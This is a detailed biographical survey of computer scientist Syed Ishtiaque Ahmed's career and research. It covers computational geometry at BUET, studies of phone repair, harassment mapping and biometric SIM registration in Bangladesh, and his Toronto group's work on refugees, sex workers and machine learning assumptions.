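# Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed: from BUET and Cornell to human-computer interaction at the University of Toronto

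## Training in Bangladesh and at Cornell

Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed is a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Toronto, with a cross-appointment in the Faculty of Information. He studies and builds technology with marginalized communities, many of them in Bangladesh, where he trained, and directs the research group Third Space. According to his faculty profile, *Ishtiaque Ahmed*, his research is at the intersection of human-computer interaction and artificial intelligence.

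Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computing systems. Much of Ahmed's work also belongs to information and communication technologies and development (ICTD), the research field on computing in poorer regions and communities. One of his main methods is ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods observing and talking with people in their own setting. HCI researchers publish many of their main results as peer-reviewed conference papers. Two leading conferences appear throughout Ahmed's record: the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems (CHI) and the Conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing (CSCW). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, runs both.

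### Geometry at BUET

Ahmed earned his first two degrees, both in computer science and engineering, at Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology (BUET), a public university in Dhaka. He finished the BSc in March 2009 and the MSc in 2011. While he began the master's, he lectured briefly at United International University, also in Dhaka. BUET hired him as a lecturer in autumn 2009, and he stayed until the summer of 2011.

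Ahmed's curriculum vitae, from about 2019, lists five courses that he taught in those two years. Long before he wrote about the ethics of artificial intelligence, he taught its technical side in a course he gave three times, to classes of 60. He also taught pattern recognition, the sorting of data such as images or signals into categories, once. The other courses were C and C++ programming, software engineering, and computational geometry, which he shared with a colleague.

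Ahmed's first research was in computational geometry, the design of algorithms for problems about shapes, and did not involve users. He worked with Masud Hasan, an assistant professor in the department, and Md. Ariful Islam, who had graduated in the same month as Ahmed. Their paper *Cutting a Cornered Convex Polygon Out of a Circle* addresses a problem that arises in cutting sheet metal, paper and leather. A convex polygon (a straight-sided shape without dents) is drawn on a circular sheet and must be cut free. Each cut must run straight across what remains of the sheet without passing through the polygon, and the piece without the polygon is then discarded. The aim is to minimize the total length of the cuts. Their order matters because a good early cut shortens the later ones.

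Bhadury and Chandrasekaran had shown that when the sheet is itself a polygon, the best cuts can involve numbers that ordinary arithmetic on the input cannot produce. Researchers therefore turned to approximation algorithms, which guarantee a total within a known multiple of the minimum. Ahmed and his co-authors gave two such algorithms for cutting a polygon from a circular sheet when the polygon lies wholly on one side of a diameter.

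L is the least possible total length of the cuts. The more precise of their two algorithms starts with the shortest single cut that separates the polygon from the centre of the circle, leaving a D-shaped piece. Any successful sequence of cuts must make that separation, and using several cuts to do it is never shorter, so this first cut is at most L long. Next, the algorithm trims the D down to the smallest rectangle that encloses the polygon. Each trimming cut is no longer than the stretch of the D's edge that it removes, so together these cuts are no longer than the D's perimeter. That perimeter consists of a chord, at most L long, and an arc of no more than half a circle, which is at most π/2 times as long as the chord. The trimming cuts therefore total at most (1 + π/2)L, or about 2.57L. Finally, the algorithm frees the polygon from the rectangle by cutting along the polygon's edges, using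 an existing method by another researcher, Tan, whose cuts total at most (1.5 + √2)L, or about 2.91L. The bounds for the three steps add up to about 6.48L.

The running time of this method grows with the cube of n, the number of edges of the polygon. The other algorithm is much faster, taking time proportional to n, but its guarantee weakens as n grows. After boxing the polygon into a few triangles, it cuts along the middle edge of each uncut stretch of the boundary. It repeats this on the shorter stretches that remain, finishing in about log n rounds. The cuts in each round have a total length no greater than the polygon's perimeter, which is at most L, so the total over all rounds is of the order of L log n.

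These results are worst-case proofs and were not tested on real sheets. The figure of 6.48 is lower than the 7.9 that Tan had reached for polygonal sheets, but the two numbers apply to different problems. A scheme for polygonal sheets could already come arbitrarily close to the minimum, but its running time was very long. Ahmed and colleagues addressed circular sheets. Approximating a circle with a many-sided polygon makes the older methods much slower, because their running time depends on the sheet's number of sides.

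The circle paper left the three-dimensional case open, and Ahmed, Hasan and Islam (2009) addressed it in *Cutting a Convex Polyhedron Out of a Sphere*. The cuts are planes, and the total area of the new faces is guaranteed to be within a factor of order (log n)² of the minimum, a looser guarantee than in the circle paper. Ahmed presented this work in Kanazawa, Japan, in November 2009 and at a workshop at BUET the following February.

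### Speech games and street maps

The author's note in the circle paper lists computational geometry as Ahmed's only research interest. By 2011, his department at BUET described his interests as "multimodal communication" and its uses in HCI, in a notice about his award titled *CSE Lecturer Gets International Fulbright Scholarship*. The two lines of work overlapped for a while, as he was still co-teaching geometry in the spring of 2011 and had another geometry paper come out that year.

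Ahmed dates the start of his HCI group at BUET to 2009. In *User:IshtiaqueAhmedCornell*, a Wikipedia user page from his doctoral years, he called it the "first-ever" such group in Bangladesh. *Ishtiaque Ahmed*, a UC Irvine profile from the same period, makes the same claim, as does the University of Toronto's *Computer scientist Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed named Fulbright Centennial Fellow*, which calls the group a "research lab". All three sources come from Ahmed or institutions connected with him. The claim is still plausible, because Dhaka got a chapter of the ACM's special interest group on HCI, the first in the country, only in 2017, according to BanglaCHI, a network of Bangladeshi HCI researchers.

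The group's early projects are clearer than its name. In 2010 the Assistive Computing Group, which worked under BUET's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory, was developing software for autistic children, and Ahmed co-wrote papers on this work. Part of it began when M. Ehsan Hoque, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, brought to Dhaka a set of games that children control by speaking. In one of them, a car races a computer-driven car but moves only while the child speaks loudly and clearly into a microphone. Eight people in the United States had used the games over a year.

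In the magazine article *The Power of Speech*, Hoque (2010) thanked Ahmed for his help and described a team's use of games with children at Dhaka's Autism Welfare Foundation. A game with characters from the Disney film *Wall-E*, which reliably succeeded with American children, did not interest the children in Dhaka because Disney was not well known there. The team then rebuilt the games around local culture and added spoken praise in Bangla. Teachers with no computer training could make such changes after about five minutes of instruction. The team had to abandon its first session with one nine-year-old boy, but two weeks later he was learning new words and taking turns.

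This is weak evidence that the games improve speech, because it covers one child, has no comparison group, and comes from the person who designed the games. The group mentions quantitative proof on its own page but gives no figures. The *Wall-E* game failed because the children had no use for it, even though the software worked as designed. That failure is the more useful observation, since it does not depend on measuring speech.

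In the group's other project, the Autism Supported Classroom, autistic children would sit in the same class as other children, each at a computer that showed whatever was on the teacher's screen. The software would adapt the content to each autistic child's type of autism. The plan gave this job to the system "rather than the teacher", whereas the speech games had relied on teachers who knew the child. Ahmed and six co-authors published a paper on classroom software of this kind in 2011. That year he also published papers on a phone-based system for recruiting blood donors and another for collecting birth records.

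His work on OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers draw and correct, reached more people. In July 2010 Ahmed went to the project's annual conference in Girona, Spain, on one of twelve scholarships awarded worldwide, and gave a talk on the state of the map in Bangladesh. The OpenStreetMap Foundation donated five GPS receivers, and in January 2011 he set up a working group in his department. The volunteers' own history, *WikiProject Bangladesh* on the OpenStreetMap Wiki, describes the next few weeks. Students recorded positions around the BUET campus, drew the map, and had it ready for the new first-year students in February. Almost 30 people came to the first "mapping party", at a kindergarten in Dhaka, on 21 February. Five days later, five teams spread out through Old Dhaka, which they had chosen because its narrow streets, unsafe buildings and frequent fires made a good map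 urgent. In March two lecturers in Chittagong, the country's second city, started a branch with one of the five receivers.

*The challenges and prospect of OpenStreetMap in Bangladesh* (Ridwan, Ferdous and Ahmed, 2011) set out the practical argument behind this. Mobile phones were spreading fast, and location-based services, including cheap ones that run on text messages, need maps.

The volunteers' history lists no activity between the spring of 2011 and 2013, when the World Bank's Bangladesh office revived the project, but this slightly overstates the gap. In *Editing, documenting, making great maps of Bangladesh!*, an email to the Bangladeshi mappers' mailing list, Ahmed (2012) wrote from the United States that a colleague, Hasan Shahid Ferdous, was still looking after the projects and that students might resume after their exams. He also admitted that it had become "tough for me to manage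 everything personally". Ahasanul Hoque, who led the revival, later told OpenCage, a company that works with map data, that two years before their interview nearly all of Bangladesh had been blank on OpenStreetMap. So the first campaign put little on the map outside a few districts, but it brought together people who kept working with Ahmed. Md. Rashidujjaman Rifat, a BUET student who took part in the campus and Old Dhaka mapping, became a regular co-author and, in 2017, his doctoral student in Toronto.

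### Cornell, 2011 to 2017

Ahmed moved to the Department of Information Science at Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2011. An International Fulbright Science and Technology fellowship paid for the first three years. The U.S. Department of State's *Fulbright International Science and Technology Award* describes a worldwide competition for doctoral study at American universities, with about 45 winners a year. Only one or two of them came from Bangladesh, by BUET's count, and each year since the award began, one of the winners had been a lecturer in the department where Ahmed taught. The first was Md. Yusuf Sarwar Uddin, whom BUET's *CSE faculty wins prestigious scholarship* (2006) congratulated on the award.

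Several of his first publications from Cornell are computational studies of existing records: Flickr photo tags, co-authorship networks among scientists, and the ACM's library of computer science papers. In 2013 he published a study of how rickshaw pullers in Dhaka use mobile phones, and most of his publications from then on involve research with people in Bangladesh. He received a master's degree in information science from Cornell in 2014.

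Ahmed's adviser, Steven Jackson, chaired his doctoral committee, and Dan Cosley and Nicola Dell were its other members. Ahmed also wrote papers with all three, working with Jackson on mobile phone repair, with Cosley on a phone interface for people with limited literacy, and with Dell on privacy. In his thesis, "Designing for Voice", he drew on his research in Bangladesh to examine how technology can help people make themselves heard.

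After Ahmed's Fulbright funding ended in 2014, Intel provided part of his support. He was a graduate scholar of the company's Science and Technology Center for Social Computing in 2014 and 2015. According to the UC Irvine profile, he was by then studying the social side of maintaining and repairing technology, with Dhaka's repair trade as his case study.

He spent the summer of 2015 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Bangalore, India, where he gave a talk in August on the Indian ride-hailing company Ola and on ride-sharing apps in India. "Peer-to-peer in the workplace: A view from the road", which he wrote with Jacki O'Neill of the lab and others, received an honourable mention at CHI in 2016. He was a visiting researcher at New York University Abu Dhabi in the summers of 2016 and 2017. Between 2011 and 2017 he was a teaching assistant at Cornell, at first for courses in object-oriented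 programming and web systems and, in autumn 2016, for one on designing technologies for social impact.

Ahmed's CV dates his PhD to 2018, while the University of Toronto article on his Centennial fellowship dates it to 2017. According to the CV, his work at Cornell ended in the summer of 2017 and he became an assistant professor at Toronto that autumn. He had probably finished, or nearly finished, his thesis when he moved, and Cornell conferred the degree the following year. This sequence is common, but neither source explains the difference. 2018 is the better date for the degree because the CV is more detailed and comes from Ahmed himself.

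## Doctoral research on voice and technology in Bangladesh

### Voice and its three parts

Ahmed's thesis is titled "Designing for Voice: The challenges of access, autonomy, and accountability". He uses "voice" to mean people's capacity to be heard through technology. According to Call for Nation's biography *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed*, he defined voice in his doctoral research through the three parts in the subtitle. The people he studied in those early years included garment workers, evicted slum dwellers, rickshaw drivers, phone repairers and victims of sexual harassment.

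Soon after moving to Toronto, Ahmed explained why voice mattered to him in a University of Toronto article, *U of T scholar giving 'voice' to marginalized communities*. Millions of refugees "keep silent online out of fear", he said, and factory workers do not talk about oppression because they might lose their jobs. As a result, powerful groups shape most of the data that digital platforms gather. The article describes voice as both expressing thoughts and listening, so a tool that lets people speak provides only part of it if nobody listens.

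Access means people can get and use a technology, which may require literacy and identity papers as well as a device. Autonomy means they can choose what to say and say it without fear or someone else's permission. Ahmed described both in similar terms in a later lecture at KMDI, the University of Toronto's Knowledge Media Design Institute. Accountability, in its usual political sense, means those with power over others, including the people who run a system, must answer for how they use that power. Saha, Lindsay and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benefits of Community Voice* that the World Bank and similar organizations also connect "community voice" with accountability.

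Any one of these parts can be missing when the other two are present. A man who cannot read may be free to complain to officials who would act, but unable to send the message. The factory workers in Ahmed's example may have phones and a sympathetic inspector to call, but fear of dismissal keeps them quiet. A woman may report harassment safely from her own phone to authorities who then ignore her. Only the factory workers' fear comes from Ahmed; the other details are illustrative.

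He later changed the third part from accountability to justification. In the abstract of his talk *Designing for Voice*, Ahmed (2021) named access, autonomy and justification, and argued that computing often silences local voices by relying on Western scientific reasoning. The change moved the focus from whether the powerful have to answer for their actions to whose reasons count when they do. Justification points towards his later work on ethical pluralism, while accountability better fits the studies from his doctoral years.

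Saha and colleagues call "community voice" an "oft-used but ill-defined concept" in research of this kind, and add that authors rarely spell out its benefits. Ahmed's scheme partly answers this criticism by naming conditions that a researcher can check one at a time, but it does not measure whether anyone was heard. The studies below recorded how people repaired phones, got help, chose routes and registered SIM cards, and their connection to voice depends on argument.

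### Mobile phone repair in Dhaka

Ahmed's adviser, Steven Jackson, had studied repair in rural Namibia before the two worked together. He and his colleagues found repairers there altering handset software so that people could share SIM cards. Jackson, Ahmed and Rifat, the former BUET student from the mapping project, then did ethnographic fieldwork among phone repairers in Dhaka. They published their findings in two papers, "Learning, Innovation, and Sustainability among Mobile Phone Repairers in Dhaka, Bangladesh" in 2014 and "Learning to Fix" in 2015.

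They treated repair as skilled work. Apprentices learn it at the bench beside experienced repairers, and repairers collaborate on faults. Many customers cannot afford to replace a phone, so their access depends on repair. Looking back on studies of repair in Dhaka and several African countries, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) write in *Data Repair* that repair sustains access where replacement is not feasible. Extending this point from access to voice is a small step of interpretation, since a person whose only phone is broken cannot use it to speak to anyone.

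The fieldwork covered one city, but in *Values in Repair* (2016), Houston, Jackson, Ahmed and colleagues studied four sites, including two groups of amateur fixers in Brooklyn and Seattle. They asked what meaning and care people build into technology by repairing it.

Nicola Dell, Ahmed's other main research partner at Cornell, worked with him on privacy in phone repair. With three colleagues, they carried out a three-month study of repairers, apprentices and customers at ten major repair sites in Dhaka. Customers who hand over a phone also give the repairer access to their photographs, messages and contacts. Unlike doctors and lawyers, repairers are not bound by rules of confidentiality, as Rahman and colleagues note, so customers have to rely on informal trust. Customers therefore give up some control over their private lives to regain the access to voice that a phone provides.

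*Data Repair*, a study of the recovery of lost files, locked accounts and damaged documents, also complicates the picture of shared knowledge. Over six months between December 2024 and August 2025, the team did fieldwork at eleven neighbourhood shops and ten specialist outlets in Dhaka. They watched the work for almost 50 hours and interviewed 28 people: 11 neighbourhood repairers, 9 laboratory experts and 8 mediators, who take devices from customers to the experts. All 28 were men, as the team found no women in the trade.

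These repairers recorded solutions to frequent but critical problems for their future use and to train their apprentices, but restricted what they shared with local competitors. Rahman and colleagues interpret this secrecy partly as a way to stay in business. When the repairers' own notes and peers could not help, they turned to foreign forums and large language models, often with frustrating results. Much of the learning material was also in other languages.

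The earlier and later findings can both be true. Data recovery requires expensive software and precise machinery, so a solution that few others know is worth more than a common phone fix. The two periods of fieldwork were also ten years apart, so the comparison cannot show whether Dhaka's repairers have become more secretive or whether data recovery was always a more closed trade. It does show that a repair market can keep customers' devices working while making it hard for newcomers to learn.

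### Suhrid: a phone interface with a helper

Designers have often replaced text with pictures or speech to make phones usable for people who read little, but these designs still assume that each person will use the phone alone. There was already evidence for involving another person. In tests of health-care tasks in India, a live operator was up to ten times more accurate than text-based interfaces.

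In *Ecologies of use and design* (2013), Ahmed, Jackson and their colleagues studied how people with limited literacy already managed, examining both individual and social uses of mobile phones among Dhaka's rickshaw pullers. Ahmed, Jackson, Dan Cosley and three others built on this fieldwork in *Suhrid* (2015), which describes a phone interface named after a Bengali word for a friend.

Suppose that a puller wants to save a new number under a name he cannot spell. Without Suhrid, he might hand the phone to someone nearby who can read. With Suhrid, the exchange works at a distance:

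1. The puller starts with a common phone task that he cannot complete alone.
2. He uses the interface to get help from a member of his community who reads better than he does.
3. The helper assists remotely, so the two do not have to meet and the puller keeps his phone.
4. With that help, the puller completes the task on his own phone.

Suhrid's design relies on a helper the puller knows, whereas a call centre would provide a stranger to do the reading. The team linked Suhrid to the idea of a "gift economy", in which people help without charging and the help creates ties between them. They cited the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who argued that gifts carry an obligation to give something back.

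Ten rickshaw pullers in Dhaka used Suhrid for six weeks. The team studied how well the pullers could use their phones with help and how their relationships with the helpers changed. The team concluded that collaborative use could make phone use more effective and strengthen those relationships.

"Potential" is the right word here. A six-week trial with ten users can show that people are willing to ask for help and to give it, but it can hardly show whether helpers would still answer after a year, when the novelty had worn off and the researchers had left, or whether someone with few literate friends would find any help. Stronger bonds are also a mixed result if Mauss was right, because a puller who cannot repay a favour may stop asking.

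Suhrid bears most directly on access. It could increase or reduce the puller's autonomy, since he can do more with his phone but may have to let a neighbour know whom he is contacting. If the neighbour gossips, the puller's only remedy is social pressure, which is a weak form of accountability. This analysis by parts of voice is an interpretation, and the team presented the design as a study of collaboration. Ahmed and Dell returned to the privacy problem. Ahmed lists two papers with Dell and others on digital privacy when people in Bangladesh share phones, one from 2018 and "Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff" from 2019.

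### Protibadi: reporting and mapping harassment

Many women in Dhaka face sexual harassment in public places. For *Protibadi* (2014), Ahmed, Jackson and colleagues spent a year studying this harassment through surveys, interviews and focus groups with women at three universities in the city. They then built a system, also called Protibadi, which is Bengali for a person who protests. Women could use it to report harassment anonymously, and a map showed where harassment had happened.

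Most participants found the map useful for choosing routes around Dhaka, according to the news story *Sex harassment app helps women map abuse* (2014). Some also worried that it would create no-go areas for women. Ahmed replied that the map was meant to do the opposite by bringing dangerous places to the attention of the authorities, who could then act.

His reply holds only if the authorities act. If they do nothing, women still have to protect themselves by avoiding streets that men can use freely, as the worried participants had feared. In the same story, Priya Virmani, a political and economic analyst in Delhi, called the app a "great tool" but said that harassers can read the map too and may move to other parts of the city. She added that people in the region's highly patriarchal societies disagree about what counts as sexual harassment.

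A map of reports also has a statistical problem, because it shows only where women who know about the app have chosen to use it. A street without reports may be safe, or it may be one where few women own smartphones. The year of research with university students could not establish how the app would work for poorer or less educated women. *Computing beyond Gender-Imposed Limits* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) analyses the wider issue of how gender inequality in Bangladesh affects user research, design, deployment and use. Its second author, Nova Ahmed, had also worked on Protibadi.

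A later student project, also called *Protibadi*, addressed another weakness of safety apps. Many require a woman to take out her phone and send her location, and Mahmud, Mirza and Nabila (2016) warned that this can draw the harasser's attention. They combined an Android app with a portable defence device. Their objection applies to anything a woman must operate during an attack, but not to reporting afterwards.

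Ahmed himself clearly links Protibadi to voice. The University of Toronto article presents the app as a result of his Computing for Voice project, and KMDI lists the paper as related research for his lecture on the conditions for voice. Matching the app to particular parts of voice is again an interpretation. Its anonymity supports autonomy, because a woman can speak without exposing herself to blame or revenge. It is weakest on accountability, because it could collect reports but could not make anyone act on them.

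### Biometric SIM registration

In December 2015 the Bangladeshi government began to require fingerprints for every mobile SIM card. Phone companies collected the prints and sent them to a national database to check them against identity records. The government wanted to trace phones used in crimes to their owners, after extremists had murdered more than ten writers, bloggers and publishers since 2013.

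Ahmed, Hoque, Dell and colleagues studied the programme while it was under way and presented their paper, *Privacy, Security, and Surveillance in the Global South*, at CHI in 2017. Between March and June 2016, Ahmed spent two hours at each of 30 registration points in Dhaka, from company service centres to grocery shops and roadside booths. The team interviewed 30 people who ran these points and 34 customers. They also interviewed 30 university students and 52 people from 30 families, with ten families in each of three income bands. An online survey drew 606 responses. The paper reports over 150 hours of interview data, although the typical lengths it gives for the interviews and home visits add up to less than 100.

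Registration took about ten minutes. A customer showed an identity document, filled in a form, gave prints of both thumbs and index fingers, and entered a passcode sent by text message. Confirmation could take two more days.

The government's rules linked each SIM to one responsible owner, but people in Dhaka did not use phones that way. Many bought phones second-hand with the SIM still inside, and some discovered at the booth that the card was in a stranger's name. One rickshaw driver, told that the phone he had paid for was not his, asked, "Why? Because I am poor?" The owner of a rickshaw garage brought about 70 phones for his drivers, but the limit was 20 SIMs a person. He and the booth's operator agreed that his wife, brother and son would register 20 each, so the records would name him and these relatives instead of the drivers using the phones.

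Within families, the team met nine cases of a senior man registering all his relatives' SIMs in his own name, and found only one family in which the wife had registered by herself. Some women had reason to avoid the booths, because the staff were mostly men who had to hold customers' hands to take their fingerprints. One student had earlier registered under a man's name to avoid harassment over the phone.

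Other people could not register at all. Sixteen had no identity card of their own. Four day labourers, including one who broke bricks for a living, had fingertips too worn or burnt for the machine to read. These people risked losing phone access because the government planned to cut off unregistered SIMs.

Of the survey's respondents, 77 per cent disliked the system and 15 per cent supported it. These figures are weak evidence of national opinion because Ahmed recruited respondents through two posts on his own Facebook page, and he and his colleagues warn against generalizing from them. The 172 written comments are more useful because they show a range of reasons. Seventy-three people feared that the government would exploit the system politically, and 41 objected that it violated their privacy. One of the 36 supporters pointed out that citizens had already given the state their fingerprints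 for voter registration.

Fears about the phone companies had some basis. According to the paper, the companies told the High Court that they were not storing fingerprints, but The Daily Star's *HC questions legality* reported at the time of the court challenge that four of the five private operators had admitted doing so. Ten of the team's participants said they would refuse to register, and eleven planned to wait until the deadline, all hoping that the scheme would collapse. The scheme survived, and by May 2016 people had re-registered over 100 million SIMs, more than 76 per cent of active connections, according to Biometric Update's *100 million mobile SIMs registered with subscribers' biometric details in Bangladesh*. Because people faced disconnection if they did not comply, the total is weak evidence that they consented.

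Ahmed and colleagues argue that surveillance can suppress people's voices where the constitution does not protect privacy. One professor wrote in the survey that a law on internet use had already "suppressed our voice online" and that the new system would do the same to everyday conversation. Such suppression is a loss of autonomy, but the study recorded people's fears and did not measure whether they spoke less afterwards.

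The team's oversight proposals correspond to accountability in Ahmed's three-part scheme, although they do not use the scheme itself. The team wanted the government to log and publicly justify every use of the fingerprint database, and independent civil society to monitor and approve access. They also suggested registering each SIM to its user instead of its owner. This would suit shared and second-hand phones better, but it would also give the state a more accurate record of who was speaking, which would make independent oversight more necessary.

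## The Third Space group at Toronto

Ahmed founded Third Space in 2017, the year he joined the University of Toronto's Department of Computer Science as an assistant professor. The group belongs to the Dynamic Graphics Project (DGP), a lab in the department that also houses HCI researchers.

His first large equipment grant had little to do with his work in Bangladesh. In 2018 he and 29 other Toronto researchers shared $7.3 million from the Canada Foundation for Innovation's John R. Evans Leaders Fund. With Tovi Grossman, who was about to join the department, he planned a workshop where people, drones and robots would collaborate on complicated jobs such as building a house, so that fewer people had to be on site. In its announcement, the University of Toronto tied this plan to voice, since the collaborators would have to express themselves and listen. The connection is weak, because people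 in Dhaka kept quiet out of fear or could not use a phone, and neither problem much resembles coordinating a drone. Third Space's publication list for 2019 and early 2020 includes papers on electronic waste, refugees, sexual harassment and village health care, but none on drones or robots.

In his CV, Ahmed puts the foundation's 2018 grant at 625,000 Canadian dollars. An equal share of the fund would have been about 243,000, so his figure may include money from other sources.

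### Members, methods and collaborators

Around 2020, Third Space invited students from computer science, electrical engineering, information science, design, anthropology, sociology and gender studies. Of the eight people then working with Ahmed, seven were in computer science and one was in information science, though one of the computer scientists, Dina Sabie, had trained as an architect.

Ahmed and his team begin with fieldwork, talking to people in a community about their culture, practices, history and politics. He told the University of Toronto that "only then you can design an application that can help them". The group interprets what it learns with ideas from critical theory and political science. It also draws on design fiction, which uses imaginary products and futures to think about technology. Its technical methods include mobile computing, augmented reality and natural language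 processing, the computer analysis of human language.

The work of Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, who had mapped Old Dhaka as a BUET student, covers much of this range. "The Breaking Hand" (2019), which he wrote with Hasan Mahmud Prottoy and Ahmed, examines the skills and suffering of an electronic-waste worker's hand in Bangladesh. It received an honourable mention at CHI. In 2023 Rifat, Ahmed and others published Vio-Lens, a data set on communal violence. According to its abstract in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, the collection contains more than 168,000 YouTube comments on videos known for inciting violence in Bangladesh and West Bengal, of which the team labelled 6,046. Its best classifier scored about 71 per cent on a measure that balances missed posts against false alarms, so human moderators would still have a good deal of work to do.

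Sharifa Sultana was a collaborator but does not appear on the group's membership list from that time. In 2019 she and Ahmed published papers on witchcraft, access to health care, and women's fears of mobile phones, all set in the Bangladeshi countryside. By 2025 she was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Nusrat Jahan Mim, who was at Harvard University by 2025, wrote with Ahmed and Jackson in 2015 about displacement in Bangladesh. Her later work with Ahmed includes a 2025 paper on designing text-to-image AI tools around communities of artists.

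Of these colleagues outside BUET, Shion Guha has worked with Ahmed the longest. They began with the Flickr study at Cornell and later studied phone repair and SIM registration. Guha is now in Toronto's Faculty of Information. Priyank Chandra, also in the faculty, wrote with Ahmed about informal technology markets in 2017 and then joined Third Space as a postdoctoral fellow. Chandra is now an assistant professor and directs his own group, STREET Lab.

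### Refugees and Canada's online services

Sabie began her doctorate under Ahmed with considerable experience of the problem she wanted to study. She had spent two years advising and interpreting for Syrian and Iraqi refugees by the time Haikara (2018) profiled her for the university.

HCI researchers had mostly studied what refugees need soon after they arrive. *Moving into a technology land* (Sabie and Ahmed, 2019) examines the longer process of settling in Canada. It draws on three years of fieldwork and on interviews with 19 refugees, four sponsors and three refugee workers. Ahmed had been at Toronto for less than two years when the paper came out, so the fieldwork probably includes Sabie's earlier work as an adviser.

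The refugees had phones and network connections but still struggled to find information, jobs and public transport. Sabie told Haikara that many of the refugees she knew stayed within two kilometres of their apartment, or knew a single bus route to the mall. In their home countries they had walked or taken taxis, and where public transport existed, mostly men used it. The people she told about an app for finding buses had never used one. Having a phone was not enough, because such an app helps people who already think of the bus as a way to get around.

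Women fell further behind than men because of limited schooling, cultural constraints and family duties. Sabie and Ahmed also found that refugees were exposed to online security problems, and that each of the five sources they used to learn about technology had drawbacks.

Sabie and Ahmed's explanation is that designers probably built Canada's systems for local residents and skilled migrants, who tend to be educated, know the language and have used similar technology at school or work. They blame neither the systems nor the refugees. They call for infrastructure that does not depend on language, education or social contacts, and for applications that help refugees where existing systems are hard to change. They also want host communities to reach out to newcomers.

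The bridging applications are the more practical proposal, since it is hard to imagine a job site that requires no language. The comparison with other migrants is weaker. Sabie and Ahmed argue that refugees are more likely to be shut out than economic migrants, but they interviewed no economic migrants and relied on other researchers' studies of them.

### Phones in the Daulatdia brothel

*Computing and the Stigmatized* (Saha, Nowsher and colleagues, 2024) studied technology among sex workers at Daulatdia, a legal brothel in Bangladesh and one of the largest in the world. The paper won a Best Paper award at CHI. Its first author, Pratyasha Saha, was at BRAC University in Dhaka, and Ahmed and Mim were among her co-authors. Saha described the fieldwork at greater length in her master's thesis, for which Ahmed was the external examiner.

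Saha (2025) did the fieldwork for *Online Visibility and Digital Privacy Practices of the Sex Workers in Bangladesh* from May to July 2023. Two local organizations that provide health care and other services introduced her to the first 12 women. From mid-June she approached another 13 herself, in different parts of the brothel, because relying on the organizations might have biased the sample or made the women less candid. She interviewed all 25 in their own rooms, for about 50 minutes each, and paid each woman 500 taka, roughly an hour's earnings. Because many of the women could not read, she asked for spoken consent.

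She also watched daily life at tea stalls, dance rooms and shops offering digital services, for about 12 hours on each day in the field. The thesis gives the total as over 100 hours. If the total was close to 100 hours, the "three-month" ethnography amounted to perhaps nine full days, spread over a longer period.

The brothel's legal status protects the women less than it might seem to. Traffickers sell some of them to madams, who make them work off the purchase price. Women rent rooms for about 200 to 500 taka a day. Some clients act as "pseudo-husbands" and restrict what the women do offline and online. A phone helps the women find customers and earn money, but other people may try to control how they use it.

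The women found ways around some of these limits. They kept separate digital spaces for work and family. One used the streaming app Bigo Live to broadcast a still screen on which she had drawn her phone number. Another earned money from TikTok. Trusting a client could also be risky. One client helped a woman trade cryptocurrency, which she did not know was illegal.

Some of the exposure came from the state. The address on one woman's national identity card included the Bengali word for "brothel". Showing such a card to register a SIM could reveal a woman's work to a stranger. She would have access in Ahmed's sense, but less autonomy.

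Saha emphasizes the women's creativity despite their limited technical knowledge, but creativity did not help the woman in the cryptocurrency case recognize the risk. The study also covers only one brothel. In October 2024, after the CHI paper, Saha interviewed five urban sex workers outside the legal brothels. They checked clients' social media accounts and asked for part of the payment in advance. Five interviews are too few to establish how legal status affects sex workers' use of technology.

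### Assumptions in machine learning

Ahmed has also studied the people who build AI. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) asked machine learning practitioners what they mean by an assumption and what they do when they find one. They presented the paper, *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, at CHI. Ahmed and Guha co-supervised the work, and Sultana was another co-author.

The team borrowed its main idea from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. An assumption is a premise that someone uses to support a "target", which is a conclusion or goal. If a developer removes a column from a data set, the premise is that the column does not matter, and the target may be a simpler model. Once both are stated, a colleague can ask whether the premise is true and whether the target is worth having.

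Fifty-two people answered the team's call on Slack and LinkedIn, and the team chose 22 with substantial relevant experience, 18 of them in the Global North. Most were engineers, data scientists or managers. In video interviews that averaged an hour, they described their own work and then analysed excerpts from the documentation of the large language models PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2. The team used the excerpts to bring out assumptions that people would not think to mention when asked directly.

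Some participants treated assumptions as fixed starting points outside the technical work. One developer's most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", because otherwise there would be no work to do. Others tied assumptions to particular decisions about data, models or business goals. These assumptions were easier to identify, but also easier to excuse as a necessary part of the job.

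Teams often looked for assumptions only after something surprised them. One technical lead described checking for data leakage, where a model gets information it should not have, after results were better than expected. A wrong assumption that produces an ordinary-looking result may therefore never get checked.

Attempts to reduce confusion could create more of it. A machine learning scientist replaced numerical confidence scores with "high", "medium" and "low" because users took the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 too seriously, but people then had to decide what the labels meant. Written records did not always help either. One data scientist saw the safety reports that accompany language models as just "terms and conditions".

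Mothilal and colleagues propose that practitioners write down each assumption with its target, note whether either was left unstated, and identify whether the assumption concerns the meaning of the target, the choice of action, or how the action will achieve the target. The team tried this on the PaLM 2 report, whose authors had answered "No" when asked whether they had prioritized any groups of annotators, the people who label data. If the target was inclusive hiring, one unstated assumption was that hiring stays inclusive when no group gets priority.

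This is a clear way to break down a one-word answer, but busy teams may not use it. A designer in the study complained about a risk questionnaire that let people list terrible risks and then pass by writing a plan to mitigate them, and teams could treat a form for assumptions the same way. The participants had also volunteered to talk about assumptions for an hour, so their colleagues probably think about the subject less.

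Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed, with Joanna Roy, then applied informal logic to the models' own explanations. Their paper, *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), appeared in the 2026 Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on five data sets of possibly toxic text. Each model first judged whether a text was toxic and listed its reasons. The team then checked whether the list needed more reasons, and tested the reasons separately. Each reason for a "toxic" verdict should be enough by itself, while every reason for a "not toxic" verdict should be necessary, since leaving one out would leave a possible harm unexamined.

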